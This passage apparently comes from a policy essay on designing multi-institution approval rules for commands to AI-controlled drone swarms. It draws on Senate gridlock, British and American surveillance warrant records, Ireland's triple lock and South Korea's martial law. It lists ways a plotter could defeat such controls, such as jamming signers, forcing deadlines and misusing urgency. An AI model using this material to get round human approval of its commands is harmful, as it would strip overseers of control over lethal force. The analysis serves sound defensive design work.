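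These four figures add up to 766, but the article gives the total as 718, or 37 per cent of the bills. Its introduction puts the share at 45 per cent, which may be left over from an earlier draft, since Przeworski quotes the same percentage from a 2009 version of the research. By either percentage, the Senate stopped more than a third of the bills the House sent it, largely through inaction.

Iaryczower and colleagues then estimated a model in which each bill is either good or bad and each member has some private information about which. In the model, a large House majority suggests that many members had favourable information, so the Senate passes only bills with enough House support. They estimated that this threshold averaged about four fifths of the House, ranging from 62 per cent for foreign relations bills to 89 per cent for spending bills. Przeworski expresses the average as 74.4 per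 cent of Congress, since four fifths of the House plus half of the Senate is 398 of the 535 members.

Przeworski also shows that a small difference between two chambers can have this effect. About 81 per cent of members of Congress sit in the House. If a bill's supporters were spread evenly, a bare majority of all members could pass it in both chambers. But if 86 per cent of its supporters sat in the House, the bill would need about two thirds of all members to pass the Senate.

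According to the model, Congress rejected good bills about twice as often as it passed bad ones. The ratio was about 1.5 for foreign relations bills. Congress rejected nearly 60 per cent of the good bills from the Judiciary Committee and passed fewer than 1 per cent of the bad ones. Spending bills were the only exception to the pattern.

This is decent evidence that a second institution makes approval much harder than the formal rules suggest. The model predicted that the Senate would pass 28 per cent of the bills, and it actually passed 20 per cent. A model based only on members' ideology predicted 95 per cent under majority rule, and 78 per cent even if the Senate required a three-fifths majority. The evidence for the two-to-one ratio is weaker, because Iaryczower and colleagues inferred which bills were good from the votes and didn't check how the laws turned out. Unlike a rejected bill,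 a request to stop a gunman also can't be resubmitted the next year.

A low refusal rate isn't always a good sign either. Brown and Garlick's *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism* covers more than 180,000 bills in 44 American states from 2009 to 2018. On average, the second chamber passed 73.4 per cent of the bills it received from the first. That share was about 11 percentage points lower in states with fairly long sessions than in those with fairly short ones. Political differences between the chambers had only a modest effect, which is a little surprising if Tsebelis is right.

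Brown and Garlick's explanation is that legislators with little time trust the other chamber to have examined the bill. In Utah, whose annual session has 33 working days, a typical bill that passed got 6.7 minutes on the floor of its first chamber and 4.7 minutes in the second, including voting time. If an AI approval panel accepts 99 per cent of requests, the requests may be excellent, or the panel may be reading very little of them.

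A designer could use drills to tell these apart. An outside body could send signers realistic test requests, some justified and some not, through a channel that can't arm anything. After a few hundred tests, the designer could replace the invented 10 per cent figures with measured ones, at least for honest mistakes. Corrupt signers would probably recognise a drill or behave well in case it was one.

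### How the Senate removed its own 60-vote rule

A rule that blocks too much may not last. From 1975, the US Senate generally needed 60 of its 100 members to end debate on a nomination, so 41 senators could block a vote on a nominee. In November 2013, after Republicans blocked three of President Obama's nominees to an important appeals court, the Democratic majority reduced the requirement to a simple majority for all nominations except those to the Supreme Court.

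Formally changing the Senate's rules can require a two-thirds vote to end debate. The Democrats avoided this by raising a point of order and overturning the presiding officer's ruling, which took only a simple majority. They won 52 to 48. In April 2017, after Democrats blocked Neil Gorsuch's nomination to the Supreme Court, the Republicans, by then in the majority, used the same method to remove the remaining exception, also by 52 to 48. The Senate confirmed Gorsuch the next day.

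In both years, the senators frustrated by the rule had enough votes to abolish it. The 60-vote requirement had protected minorities only as long as the majority tolerated it. The exception for the Supreme Court, which the Democrats presumably thought worth keeping, lasted less than four years.

Gridlock is therefore a safety problem too. A president who can show that an approval rule has blocked a third of all justified commands will have a strong case for repealing it, and repeal will also remove the protection against a coup. On the invented figures, the president would have far fewer examples of blocked justified commands under the three-of-four rule. But frequent blocking doesn't always lead to quick repeal. The requirement survived 38 years before the first of these changes, and neither change applied to legislation.

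An approval rule should be at least as hard to repeal as it is to satisfy. In the United States, an ordinary law can't ensure this, because one Congress can't stop a later one from repealing it. Congress could delay the effect of any repeal until after the following election, but a determined majority could repeal that provision first. Only a constitutional amendment would offer firm protection.

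### When a second opinion is worth its cost

The easiest way to reduce gridlock is to require fewer approvals. In *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, Vermeule (2011) treats second chambers, judicial review and similar arrangements as ways of getting a second opinion, and asks when this is worth the trouble. A second opinion can let tempers cool, add a different point of view and increase public confidence. It also takes time, costs money and can leave two authorities disagreeing.

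A second opinion helps more when the first decision-maker is less accurate and when the two tend to make different mistakes. Vermeule notes that adding less competent people can improve a group's decisions if their errors run in the opposite direction. For example, a judge who knows little about drones may still be a useful check on officers who tend to overestimate threats. When experts share the same training, adding more of them soon stops helping much. A review of experiments on estimating quantities found that three to six opinions gave most of the available gain in accuracy, before accounting for the time and expense of getting them.

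Vermeule measures the stakes by the difference between the available choices, and by this measure a powerful system doesn't always need many approvals. If either of two search routes would work for a swarm of 1,000 drones, the officer's choice between them matters little. Delay can also outweigh any gain in accuracy, which is why a patient in an emergency shouldn't wait for a second doctor's opinion.

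People may also behave differently when they expect a review. Some doctors take more care when they know a colleague will check their diagnosis. Others become careless because they expect the colleague to catch any mistake, or choose the most conventional diagnosis because it is the easiest to defend. An officer requesting armed drones could react in any of these ways. Making officers answer for every request a signer rejects would discourage careless requests, but might also discourage justified ones that look unusual.

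These standards support requiring approval for only a short list of commands. Arming drones over a city should require approval, while redirecting an unarmed search or shooting down an incoming missile should not.

Vermeule prefers advisory opinions, all else being equal, because they avoid the question of what happens when the advisers disagree. The analysis assumes that everyone shares the same goals, so it applies to a president who wants to make good decisions but not to one planning a coup, who would ignore the advice. Advice is therefore a reasonable substitute for approval when the main danger is an honest mistake, as it often is abroad, but it works poorly for dangerous domestic commands.

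### Which remedies cost the most safety

Designers have some ways to reduce gridlock when a command needs several approvals. The next table applies them to the strictest rule, which requires approval from two of three signers in every institution, and uses the same invented probabilities.

| Change to the rule | Justified commands blocked | Chance of a corrupt quorum | What a plotter could do |
|---|---:|---:|---|
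| No change | 41.4% | 0.0034% | |
| Give every signer an alternate | 34.5% | Up to 0.038% | Cut off an honest signer to get the alternate |
| Use a duty roster, so that each signer answers 99% of the time | 34.5% | 0.0034% | Wait for a favourable shift |
| Accept any three institutions | 7.9% | 0.17% | Ignore the most stubborn institution |
| Use the roster and accept any three | 5.3% | 0.17% | Both of the above |
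| Set a deadline and count silence as refusal | 41.4% | 0.0034% | Rush the signers |
| Set a deadline and count silence as consent | About 34% | Up to 100% | Cut off every signer |

Alternates help less than one might expect. If each has a 90 per cent chance of answering when the main signer doesn't, somebody answers for each seat 99 per cent of the time. The rule still blocks 34.5 per cent of justified commands, because an alternate doesn't help when a court refuses to approve. If the plotter can choose whether the main signer or the alternate answers, perhaps by jamming the judge's phone, the risk of a corrupt quorum rises about elevenfold, though it stays small here because of the internal threshold of two.

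Adding alternates is a much worse trade-off under the one-from-each rule. If each institution adds three deputies, any one of whom can sign for it, the share of justified commands blocked falls only from 34.7 to 34.4 per cent, while the chance of a corrupt quorum rises from 0.89 to 6.0 per cent. An alternate should therefore sign only when somebody outside the executive has confirmed that the main signer is unavailable, and never because the main signer has refused.

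Duty rosters improve availability without adding people who could be corrupt. Two of the three judges might always be on call, with secure phones and no other duties. A plotter who knows the schedule could wait for a weak pair. Keeping the roster secret and changing it at random would help, though someone would also need to watch the people who run it. Contacting all the institutions at once also saves time. If each review takes 30 minutes, four take two hours in a row but only 30 minutes at once.

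Accepting approval from any three of the four institutions is the only change in the table that deals with refusals. It cuts the share of justified commands blocked from 41.4 to 7.9 per cent, but makes a corrupt quorum about 50 times as likely, and the real risk is higher if the executive controls the military. A designer could limit the risk by applying the weaker rule only to commands that people can quickly reverse. For example, unarmed drone surveillance of a riot might need approval from three institutions, while arming the drones would need all four.

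Reducing mistaken refusals would also help. If each institution wrongly refused 5 per cent of the time instead of 10, the strictest rule would block 27.3 per cent of justified commands and the three-of-four rule 3.2 per cent. Better evidence and clearer legal standards could prevent some mistaken refusals without making bad commands easier to approve. Pressuring signers to approve more often would probably increase approvals of both justified and bad commands.

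**Deadlines** prevent a request from waiting forever, but they can also weaken the bargaining position of the people who have to decide. Facchini and Testa (2016), in *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms*, modelled legislators who bargain with a lobby and have limited time to pass a bill. With two chambers, a delay in one makes time more likely to run out, so legislators who want some version of the bill accept worse terms from the lobby. When time is short, a second chamber can make lobbying more effective, although with enough time it can make legislators more accountable.

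The model is about money and elections, so it is only a warning for AI commands. A president could wait until little time was left in a hostage crisis, then request 300 armed drones for the whole city when 20 around one building would be enough. Signers who wanted to save the hostages might approve the larger request. They would be under less pressure to do so if they could instead approve a smaller version that the executive had submitted in advance.

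If signers have a deadline, there must also be a rule for what happens when they don't answer. Counting silence as refusal is safe, but it lets signers block an order without giving a reason, as the Senate does when a bill dies in committee. Keeping the status quo may also cause harm. Brown and Garlick describe how horse racing temporarily became illegal in Massachusetts in 2018 because the state Senate's president held back a bill during a dispute with the leader of the other chamber. Adding signers who never answer to the named record of refusals would discourage silence while still counting it as refusal.

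**Counting silence as consent** is much more dangerous, because a plotter could keep a judge from answering instead of having to persuade the judge. In the model, it also helps very little, since an institution that objects will usually manage to say so. It would help more if most obstruction were silent, as in the Senate. Even then, it should apply only to routine matters such as renewing an unarmed mission, and Germany's experience suggests that opponents would soon learn to object every time.

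A less risky option is to let an institution delay an order without stopping it permanently. Przeworski recorded the powers of second chambers around the world for each year since 1788 and found that about 20 per cent could only delay a law or ask for reconsideration. An AI command might be delayed for 24 hours, which could be fatal in an emergency but would be tolerable for many planned operations. The delay would also defeat some plots that depend on timing. For example, an order to surround the Capitol on the day Congress counts the electoral votes would take effect a day after the count, when it would achieve very little. A president could make the request a day early, but would then have to reveal the plan while the other institutions still had time to act.

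## Surveillance approvals shared by the executive and judges

Britain and the United States already require two branches of government to approve many kinds of secret surveillance. A wiretap is much less dangerous than an armed drone, but wiretap requests share some features with AI commands that make them hard to review. They are secret and often urgent, and the official who applies knows far more than the judge who reviews. Judges in the two countries handle thousands of these requests a year, and their decisions are the best available record of how a second branch behaves when the executive repeatedly asks for its approval.

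### Britain's double lock

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a secretary of state, who is a senior cabinet minister, decides whether to issue a warrant to intercept someone's communications. Except in urgent cases, the warrant takes effect only after a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, approves the decision. This "double lock" is a cross-branch rule that requires one signer from each of two institutions.

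Under the Act, commissioners review the minister's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, rather than deciding afresh. They use the principles that courts apply when reviewing official decisions. The most lenient of these is the *Wednesbury* test, under which a decision stands unless no reasonable official could have made it, so a commissioner who applied only that test would block very few warrants.

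In 2018 Sir Adrian Fulford, the first head of the commissioners, issued a notice that took a stricter line. According to Computer Weekly's *Regulator takes tougher line than expected on surveillance warrants*, commissioners would consider for themselves whether a less intrusive method could work. Applicants would have to disclose facts that weakened their own case, such as credible evidence that the target was innocent. But ministers would keep "a very wide margin of judgment" on the aims of foreign policy and national security. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO, 2018) described the notice as a guide that doesn't bind the commissioners.

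This division of labour would suit AI commands fairly well. A judge can sensibly ask whether 20 drones would do instead of 300, but has no special ability to tell whether a foreign government is about to attack. But a president with a bad order would present it as a matter of national security, where the judge defers most.

A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the head commissioner to decide instead, unless the head commissioner made the original decision. The applicant therefore gets at most one more try, which is much safer than letting them resubmit until some judge agrees.

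Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the prime minister appoints the commissioners, but only on the joint recommendation of a group made up mostly of senior judges. They serve renewable three-year terms. Removing one early takes a vote in both Houses of Parliament, except after events such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. Renewable terms weaken the commissioners' independence, since a commissioner who wants another term needs the prime minister's goodwill. This is less of a problem for retired judges, who have less of a career left to protect.

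Funding is more worrying, because the home secretary issues many of the warrants and also sets the budget of IPCO, the office that reviews them. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) gives IPCO's allocation for 2025/26 as £15.31 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before. In October 2024 the office went from 15 commissioners working 90 days a year to 13 working 80 days, which cut their total time from 1,350 days to 1,040. IPCO expects no loss of service, and nothing suggests that the government was punishing refusals. Even so, a designer should avoid letting whoever applies for approval set the budget of whoever grants it.

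### Urgent warrants and legislators' communications

In an urgent case the minister can issue a warrant without waiting for a commissioner, who must then approve or refuse it by the end of the third working day after the day of issue. A warrant issued on a Friday can run until the following Wednesday before anyone outside the executive has ruled on it. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected, but whatever the agency did before the refusal remains lawful.

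This is tolerable for wiretaps because deleting a recording undoes some of the harm. It would be a bad model for armed drones, which can kill someone in the first minute. It could work for an easily reversed command, such as an unarmed surveillance flight.

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires a third approval, from the prime minister, to intercept the communications of a member of Parliament or of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislature. This stops a minister from spying on legislators without the prime minister's knowledge, but it adds little independence, because the prime minister can dismiss the minister. The commissioner is still the only signer from outside the executive, and the prime minister may have the strongest motive of anyone to approve if the target is a leading opponent of the government.

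Originally, nobody could stand in for the prime minister. The problem became obvious in 2020, when Boris Johnson was in intensive care with Covid-19. Since a 2024 amendment, the prime minister can name up to five secretaries of state as substitutes. A substitute can act only if the decision is urgent and the prime minister is incapacitated or has no access to secure communications, and ministers can't approve their own requests. This is a sensible way to provide substitutes, because they can't overrule a prime minister who has said no. But the Act doesn't require anyone outside the government to confirm that the prime minister is unavailable.

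### Ten refusals in 6,543 warrants

IPCO counted 363,656 warrants and authorizations of all kinds in 2024. Its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) put the 2023 total at just under 360,000, which IPCO has since corrected to 337,615. About 95 per cent of the 2024 total was for communications data, which covers details such as who contacted whom and when, but generally not what they said. IPCO's own staff decide most of those requests, and judges see very few of them.

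The commissioners considered a much smaller number of warrants:

| Type of warrant, 2024 | Considered by a commissioner | Refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intercepting a target's communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hacking a target's equipment | 3,036 | 8 |
| Examining a target's material within bulk collections | 209 | 0 |
| Collecting communications or data in bulk | 80 | 0 |
| Holding bulk datasets about individuals | 159 | 1 |
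| Total | 6,543 | 10 |

The commissioners refused 0.15 per cent of these warrants, as well as three of 144 requests to keep material covered by lawyer–client privilege. The warrant total slightly overstates how often the double lock was used as Parliament usually describes it, because under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* the heads of law enforcement agencies, not ministers, issue some of the hacking warrants.

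Agencies use the urgent route regularly. It accounted for 264 of the interception warrants and 565 of the targeted hacking warrants, or about one in seven warrants across the two types.

Some of the most sensitive decisions need only the executive's approval. In 2024, secretaries of state issued 92 authorizations for acts abroad by Britain's foreign intelligence and signals intelligence agencies, and 436 warrants to interfere with property or radio signals, none of which needed a commissioner's approval. A low refusal rate doesn't reflect these decisions, because they never go to a judge.

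### The American surveillance court

The United States has had a Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court since 1978. Its 11 judges come from the federal trial courts and serve a single term of up to seven years. They keep their lifetime posts there, so they depend less on the executive than the British commissioners do, although the chief justice alone chooses them.

When the American government wants to watch a suspected spy, an official swears to the facts, a senior national security official certifies the purpose, and the attorney general or an authorized deputy approves the application. A judge then decides, without starting from a minister's conclusion, whether there is probable cause (good reason to believe) that the target is a foreign power or its agent. But the American test is narrower than the British one because it leaves the executive mostly free to judge whether the surveillance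 is worthwhile.

In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance before a judge approves it, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses the order, the government generally can't use what it collected, except information that indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

The government normally has to send the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court's lawyers examine the draft and raise questions, and the government can change or withdraw it before filing a final version. U.S. Department of Justice (2026) figures for 2025 count both stages:

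| Outcome in 2025 | Proposed applications | Final applications for electronic surveillance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Granted without changes | 157 | 242 |
| Modified | 82 | 8 |
| Denied in part | 15 | None reported |
| Denied in full | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 257 | 250 |

The numbers for proposed applications come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* and cover searches of property as well as electronic surveillance. The report counts a request as denied if the government withdrew it after learning the court wouldn't grant it.

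So by one count the court approved everything that year, and by another, taken at a different stage, it changed or refused 39 per cent of what it reviewed.

### Whether judges defer or applicants prepare

Critics of the surveillance court have long called it a rubber stamp. Between 1979 and 2012 it turned down 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. Its defenders reply that officials learn what the judges require, prepare carefully and withdraw weak requests.

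The rate at which judges refuse surveillance requests doesn't show how strict they are. Conor Clarke argued in the *Stanford Law Review Online* in 2014 that officials who know a judge's standard, and lose time when a request falls short, will submit only requests that meet it. Refusals will then be rare even if the standard is strict. Clarke also pointed out that judges approve nearly all ordinary criminal wiretaps, which attract much less suspicion.

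Changes to requests are a better test, because a judge who approved everything would have no reason to ask for them. The 39 per cent figure for 2025 is decent evidence that the American court does more than rubber-stamp requests. However, narrowing one date and dropping half the targets may both count as a modification, so the figure doesn't show how large the changes were. In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that its questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters over three months, not counting typing corrections.

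Rejections were also only a small part of the scrutiny given to Britain's communications data requests. In 2024, IPCO's staff made 320,539 decisions. They rejected only 65 requests but sent back 29,129, or 9 per cent, for more work, most often because the applicant hadn't shown that the data was necessary. Police forces and other bodies withdrew another 8,558 requests before a decision.

The evidence on the double lock itself is weaker. Commissioners asked applicants for clarification in 93 cases in 2024, so they queried at most 1.4 per cent of the warrants in the table. Ministers and their lawyers may already have removed the bad requests, or the commissioners may be deferring to ministers, and the published figures fit either explanation. I trust the British warrant figures less than the American ones for this reason, though British commissioners may well be just as careful.

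The commissioners' limited time is another reason for caution. Spread over 1,040 commissioner-days, 6,543 warrants come to more than six a day per commissioner, which leaves little more than an hour for each, and the commissioners also have other approvals and inspections to do. Many warrants are routine renewals that need less time, but a commissioner who had to reconstruct the facts of a complicated case would soon fall behind.

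### When the facts are wrong

Even a strict judge can approve a bad request if the application is misleading. The best-documented example concerns Carter Page, a former foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FBI applied four times to put Page under surveillance. The FBI's director or deputy director approved each application, as did a senior official using the attorney general's authority, and a different judge granted each one.

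In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications. The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency. Nor had it said that Page had told that agency about some of the dealings with Russian intelligence officers that now looked suspicious. The FBI also kept relying on reports by a former British spy, Christopher Steele, after Steele's main source gave it a different account. Before the last application, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source, and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

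Horowitz found no documentary evidence or testimony that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications had not established probable cause.

This case gives little support to either side of the debate over refusal rates. The applicants had prepared badly, and the judges may not have deferred to them, since a demanding judge who read the same papers might also have approved. Adding signers didn't help, because all of them relied on the FBI's account. Approvals that depend on a shared source of information can fail together, as these did, even when the officials and judges have no plan to collude.

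Page's case may have been unusually bad. Horowitz's office then examined a sample of 29 other applications. By September 2021 the government had told the court of 209 errors in them, four of which it considered material. That is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers mainly checked whether the FBI had documents to support the facts it stated. They were less likely to catch omissions, which were a large part of the problem in Page's case.

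Britain has had a comparable failure. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, admitted that it had been storing intercepted data without the safeguards the law required. The commissioners had been approving warrants on the strength of MI5's assurances, which Fulford concluded were impossible to reconcile with what MI5 had known for a long time. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully and that home secretaries had unlawfully issued warrants without properly investigating the problem.

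MI5 has also misled judges outside the warrant system. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, people in MI5 who knew what an officer had told a BBC journalist let a false account of it persist, and MI5 relied on that account in two courts and a tribunal.

A simpler tactic is to refuse to show documents. While inspecting the Foreign Office in November 2023, the commissioner's office learned of assessments cited in some applications for authorizations, and it later asked to see them. The foreign secretary refused in July 2024, saying the papers were outside the commissioner's remit. A new foreign secretary handed them over that September, after the commissioner used a formal power to demand them. The authorizations didn't need a commissioner's approval, so the surveillance could continue during the dispute. A signer with a veto can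 respond much more quickly by withholding approval until the documents arrive.

### What carries over to AI commands

**Speed** is the most encouraging part of the record. Agencies approve the most urgent communications data requests themselves. Of the requests IPCO handles, it aims to decide the most urgent within six working hours and the others within one to six working days. A panel that approves AI commands could probably match these times for planned operations, but these figures are not evidence that judges could routinely review a new set of facts in ten minutes.

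A faster review process also attracts requests that don't qualify for it. The share of applications in IPCO's six-hour category more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25 per cent. Inspectors found that some public bodies were misusing the category, and the extra work delayed routine requests. After IPCO raised the problem with them, the share fell to 18 per cent by November. If a president can get quicker or weaker review by calling an AI command urgent, an outside body should check afterwards whether it was urgent.

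Surveillance judges avoid being overwhelmed partly by not approving every target. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates American intelligence, estimates that agencies targeted 349,823 foreigners abroad in 2025 under a programme called Section 702. The surveillance court approves the categories of intelligence and the rules for choosing targets, but not the individual names. It does approve orders for electronic surveillance case by case, and those covered between 500 and 999 people. This difference is very close to the one between approving a mandate for an AI and approving a single command. Because so much can happen under a mandate, the most dangerous uses have to remain subject to case-by-case approval.

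**Specialist staff** matter nearly as much as the judges. British commissioners can consult lawyers, inspectors and a panel of technology experts. Inspectors carried out 393 inspections in 2024, and a commissioner who learns that an agency has broken the rules can be more sceptical of its next request. For AI commands, inspectors would need access to the drones' logs to compare what a commander told the signers with what the machines did. They would also need to examine any AI system that helped write the request. IPCO already treats such tools as part of its remit.

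After the Page case, Congress gave the American court's own lawyers a more adversarial job. A 2024 law requires those designated by the presiding judge to write an analysis of the weaknesses in each application to watch an American. The same law sends renewals to the original judge where possible. That judge will more easily notice when the applicant's account has changed, but may be reluctant to admit a mistake. A designer could keep the same judge and assign a different lawyer to look for weaknesses in each renewal.

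**Dependence on the applicant's facts** is the hardest problem to fix. A judge considering a wiretap request has days to ask questions and still may not learn what the applicant left out, while a judge asked to approve armed drones during a siege might have 30 minutes. A duty to disclose contrary evidence helps only if somebody can later discover and punish a breach, which nobody could do after a successful coup. For dangerous domestic commands, the signers therefore need some direct access to evidence, such as live video from the drones or a telephone line to the local police chief.

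Approval also has to end when it is supposed to. In 2024, an internal MI5 review found ten cases in which covert cameras kept taking pictures after their authorization had expired or after officials should have cancelled it. This can happen without anyone defying a judge, if somebody forgets to switch off a camera. A drone that checks the expiry time itself would remove most of this risk.

The executive may also act without asking judges for approval. In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without orders from the surveillance court. When the Justice Department refused to certify the programme in March 2004, the White House counsel signed in the attorney general's place and it continued. Bush agreed to changes only after the acting attorney general and the FBI director prepared to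 resign. Interception without the court's orders lasted until January 2007. Telephone companies had cooperated on the basis of letters from the executive, which is a good argument for building the judge's approval into the AI system itself, so that a letter from the White House can't replace it.

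## Military force and emergency powers divided between institutions

Orders to send in soldiers are rarer than the thousands of routine requests that surveillance judges see, and more like the AI commands that would need several approvals. Ireland and South Korea both divide such decisions between institutions. Recently, Ireland's government couldn't get an approval it needed and is now removing much of the requirement, while South Korea's president acted without the approvals he needed. Research on coups provides evidence about another arrangement, in which rival organisations each hold some of the weapons.

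### Ireland's triple lock and the end of a naval mission

Ireland's "triple lock" requires three approvals before the country sends more than 12 troops abroad: a government decision, a vote in the Dáil (the lower house of parliament) and a United Nations mandate. The UN requirement dates from 1960. In 2002 the government promised to keep all three approvals, after voters rejected an EU treaty partly out of fear for Irish neutrality.

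The mandate normally comes from the UN Security Council, where the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia each have a veto. According to *The Art of Defending*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the General Assembly can also give a mandate, but this requires two thirds of the Assembly and a majority of the Security Council, and rarely happens.

The Security Council does better on the six questions about independence than any domestic signer. The Irish government can't appoint, dismiss, pay or threaten the Council's permanent members. But they also have no duty to Ireland and may block a mission for unrelated reasons.

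Operation IRINI, an EU naval mission, inspects ships off Libya to enforce a UN arms embargo. The UN resolution authorising the inspections expired on 24 May 2026. The next day Ireland's defence minister, Helen McEntee, announced that the country's four staff would leave the mission, according to the Department of Defence's *Minister Regrets Non-Renewal of UNSC Mandate for EU Mediterranean Naval Mission* (2026).

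No country had vetoed a renewal. The Journal's *Ireland ends deployment as UN Security Council fails to renew mandate* cites sources who said France, which was responsible for proposing one, held back because it expected a Russian veto. Libya Security Monitor's *Operation IRINI continues after UN mandate expires without extension request from EU* (2026) reports that EU officials had also discussed freeing the mission from the UN so that it could act against Russia's "shadow fleet" of ships that evade sanctions. The other countries carried on under an EU mandate that runs until March 2027.

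Ireland withdrew because nobody asked for a vote. Counting vetoes would miss this case, just as counting a court's refusals misses requests that officials never send. In *Seanad Statement by the Minister for Defence, Helen McEntee TD*, McEntee complained that a veto "or indeed threat of same" can constrain Ireland.

The direct effect was small because all four people worked at headquarters. The law may not have required them to leave. The Journal reports that deployments of fewer than 12 people generally don't need the triple lock, and that the government had applied it to this mission to calm concerns about EU defence policy. McCann FitzGerald disagrees and says small deployments are exempt only from the Dáil vote. If The Journal is right, the government was partly constrained by its own promise.

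The Irish government has also found ways to act without a mandate. In 2015 Ireland couldn't join a new EU mission in the Mediterranean because the mission had no UN resolution. The navy instead rescued 17,509 migrants under a bilateral agreement with Italy, according to *Our navy's work in the Mediterranean shows importance of triple lock*, an Irish Examiner article by the researcher Niamh Ní Bhriain. This was a good outcome, but it also shows that a rule's effect depends heavily on which operations it covers. A government with worse intentions could look for a similar way around an AI approval rule.

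### The bill to drop the UN requirement

The government had decided to change the triple lock long before the IRINI mandate lapsed. In March 2025 Simon Harris, then defence minister, won cabinet approval for a bill to end what he described as Russia's power to veto Irish missions. *Tánaiste secures government approval to reform the Triple Lock* (gov.ie, 2025) records his assurance that Ireland would remain neutral. The withdrawal from IRINI gave ministers an example to support the argument they were already making.

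The bill also weakens the Dáil's part in the triple lock. RTÉ's *Legislation to remove Triple Lock expected to be enacted* reports that the government alone could send up to 50 troops, and that replacing a contingent wouldn't need another vote. One vote could therefore authorise a mission for decades, whereas German mandates usually expire after about a year. A parliamentary committee had recommended an annual review and regular renewal by both the government and the Dáil, according to the Oireachtas' *Joint Committee on Defence and National Security publishes report on pre-legislative scrutiny* (2025).

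Opponents see the UN requirement as a safeguard of neutrality. President Catherine Connolly has said it is "at the core" of Irish neutrality and called for a referendum, according to RTÉ. Ní Bhriain argues that the triple lock worked as it should in 2026, because it took Ireland out of what might become a hostile naval operation against Russia. She also considers it only a minimum safeguard, since it had allowed Ireland to join EU missions that cooperated with the Libyan coastguard. UN-commissioned investigators condemned the coastguard's treatment of migrants.

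In RTÉ's *Triple Lock safeguards 'notional', senator tells cttee*, Senator Tom Clonan pointed out that a government majority could send troops by itself once the requirement for UN approval was removed. This objection matters most for a cross-branch rule because the parties in an Irish cabinet normally control the Dáil as well. Approval from the cabinet and the Dáil may therefore amount to little more than one approval, with the UN as the only approver those parties don't control.

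The government answers that elected Irish representatives should decide where Irish troops go, which is a strong argument about legitimacy. The argument that the rule causes gridlock is weaker. Besides IRINI and the 2015 mission, the best-known example is an EU mission in Macedonia that Ireland stayed out of in 2003. Other missions may never have been proposed because a mandate looked impossible, but three known cases in 23 years don't suggest that the rule has paralysed Irish peacekeeping.

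On 21 October 2026 the government won a Dáil vote on the bill by 79 to 71 (Burne, 2026, *Dáil votes to abolish the Triple Lock by 79 votes to 71*). The bill then had to go to committee, where its opponents could delay it. The Irish Times' *Helen McEntee accuses Opposition of ‘frustrating and delaying’ Bill* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, from the opposition party Sinn Féin, wouldn't yet set a date for hearings, and that members might propose hundreds of amendments.

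A dispute within the government achieved more. Willie O'Dea, a former defence minister from the governing party Fianna Fáil, proposed requiring approval from the UN General Assembly instead of the Security Council (Loughlin, 2026, *Foreign affairs minister to consider amendment to triple lock legislation*). This would have kept the requirement for outside approval without giving any single country a veto.

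The government offered a different compromise. *UN mandate will still be needed for Irish troops to be sent* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported on 3 December that the bill would explicitly keep UN approval for peace enforcement, in which troops may use force to impose a settlement, but drop it for peacekeeping. O'Dea agreed to support the bill, and *12 Fianna Fáil TDs to back triple lock bill* (McNally, 2026) reported that 12 Fianna Fáil members of the Dáil would back it.

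If 12 of the 79 members who supported the government in October had abstained, the bill would have lost 67 to 71. This fits Elinson's argument that conflict within a party can act as a check.

The compromise also resembles a short list of dangerous AI commands, because it keeps the most independent signer, the UN, only for the missions most likely to involve fighting. Its weakness is that a government could avoid needing UN approval by labelling an enforcement mission "peacekeeping".

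### South Korea's missing signatures

At 10:29 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, which gives the army powers that normally belong to civilian authorities. The country wasn't at war. Opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly, and Yoon accused them of paralysing the state by impeaching officials and cutting the budget.

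The constitution requires the president to put a declaration of martial law before the cabinet for deliberation. The Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law explains that the prime minister and the ministers concerned must also countersign it, and that the president must notify the Assembly without delay. The cabinet doesn't have to agree, but a minister can refuse to countersign. If a majority of all members of the Assembly votes to end martial law, the president has to comply.

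Yoon gathered some ministers in his office shortly before the announcement. The meeting reportedly lasted five minutes, and nobody kept a record of it. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the Constitutional Court found that he had briefly explained his purpose to the prime minister and nine cabinet members without letting them state their opinions, and ruled that this was not deliberation. Yoon also hadn't obtained countersignatures or notified the Assembly.

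Yoon seems to have followed the rules at least in part. Prosecutors claimed that he first called only six ministers and invited more when the prime minister suggested gathering a quorum for a full cabinet meeting. They charged him with perjury for testifying that he had always intended to hold a full meeting. The Seoul High Court acquitted him in September 2026, finding that he had probably tried to meet "the minimum requirements", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026). The attendance requirement may therefore have brought more ministers into the room, but it gave them no influence over the decision.

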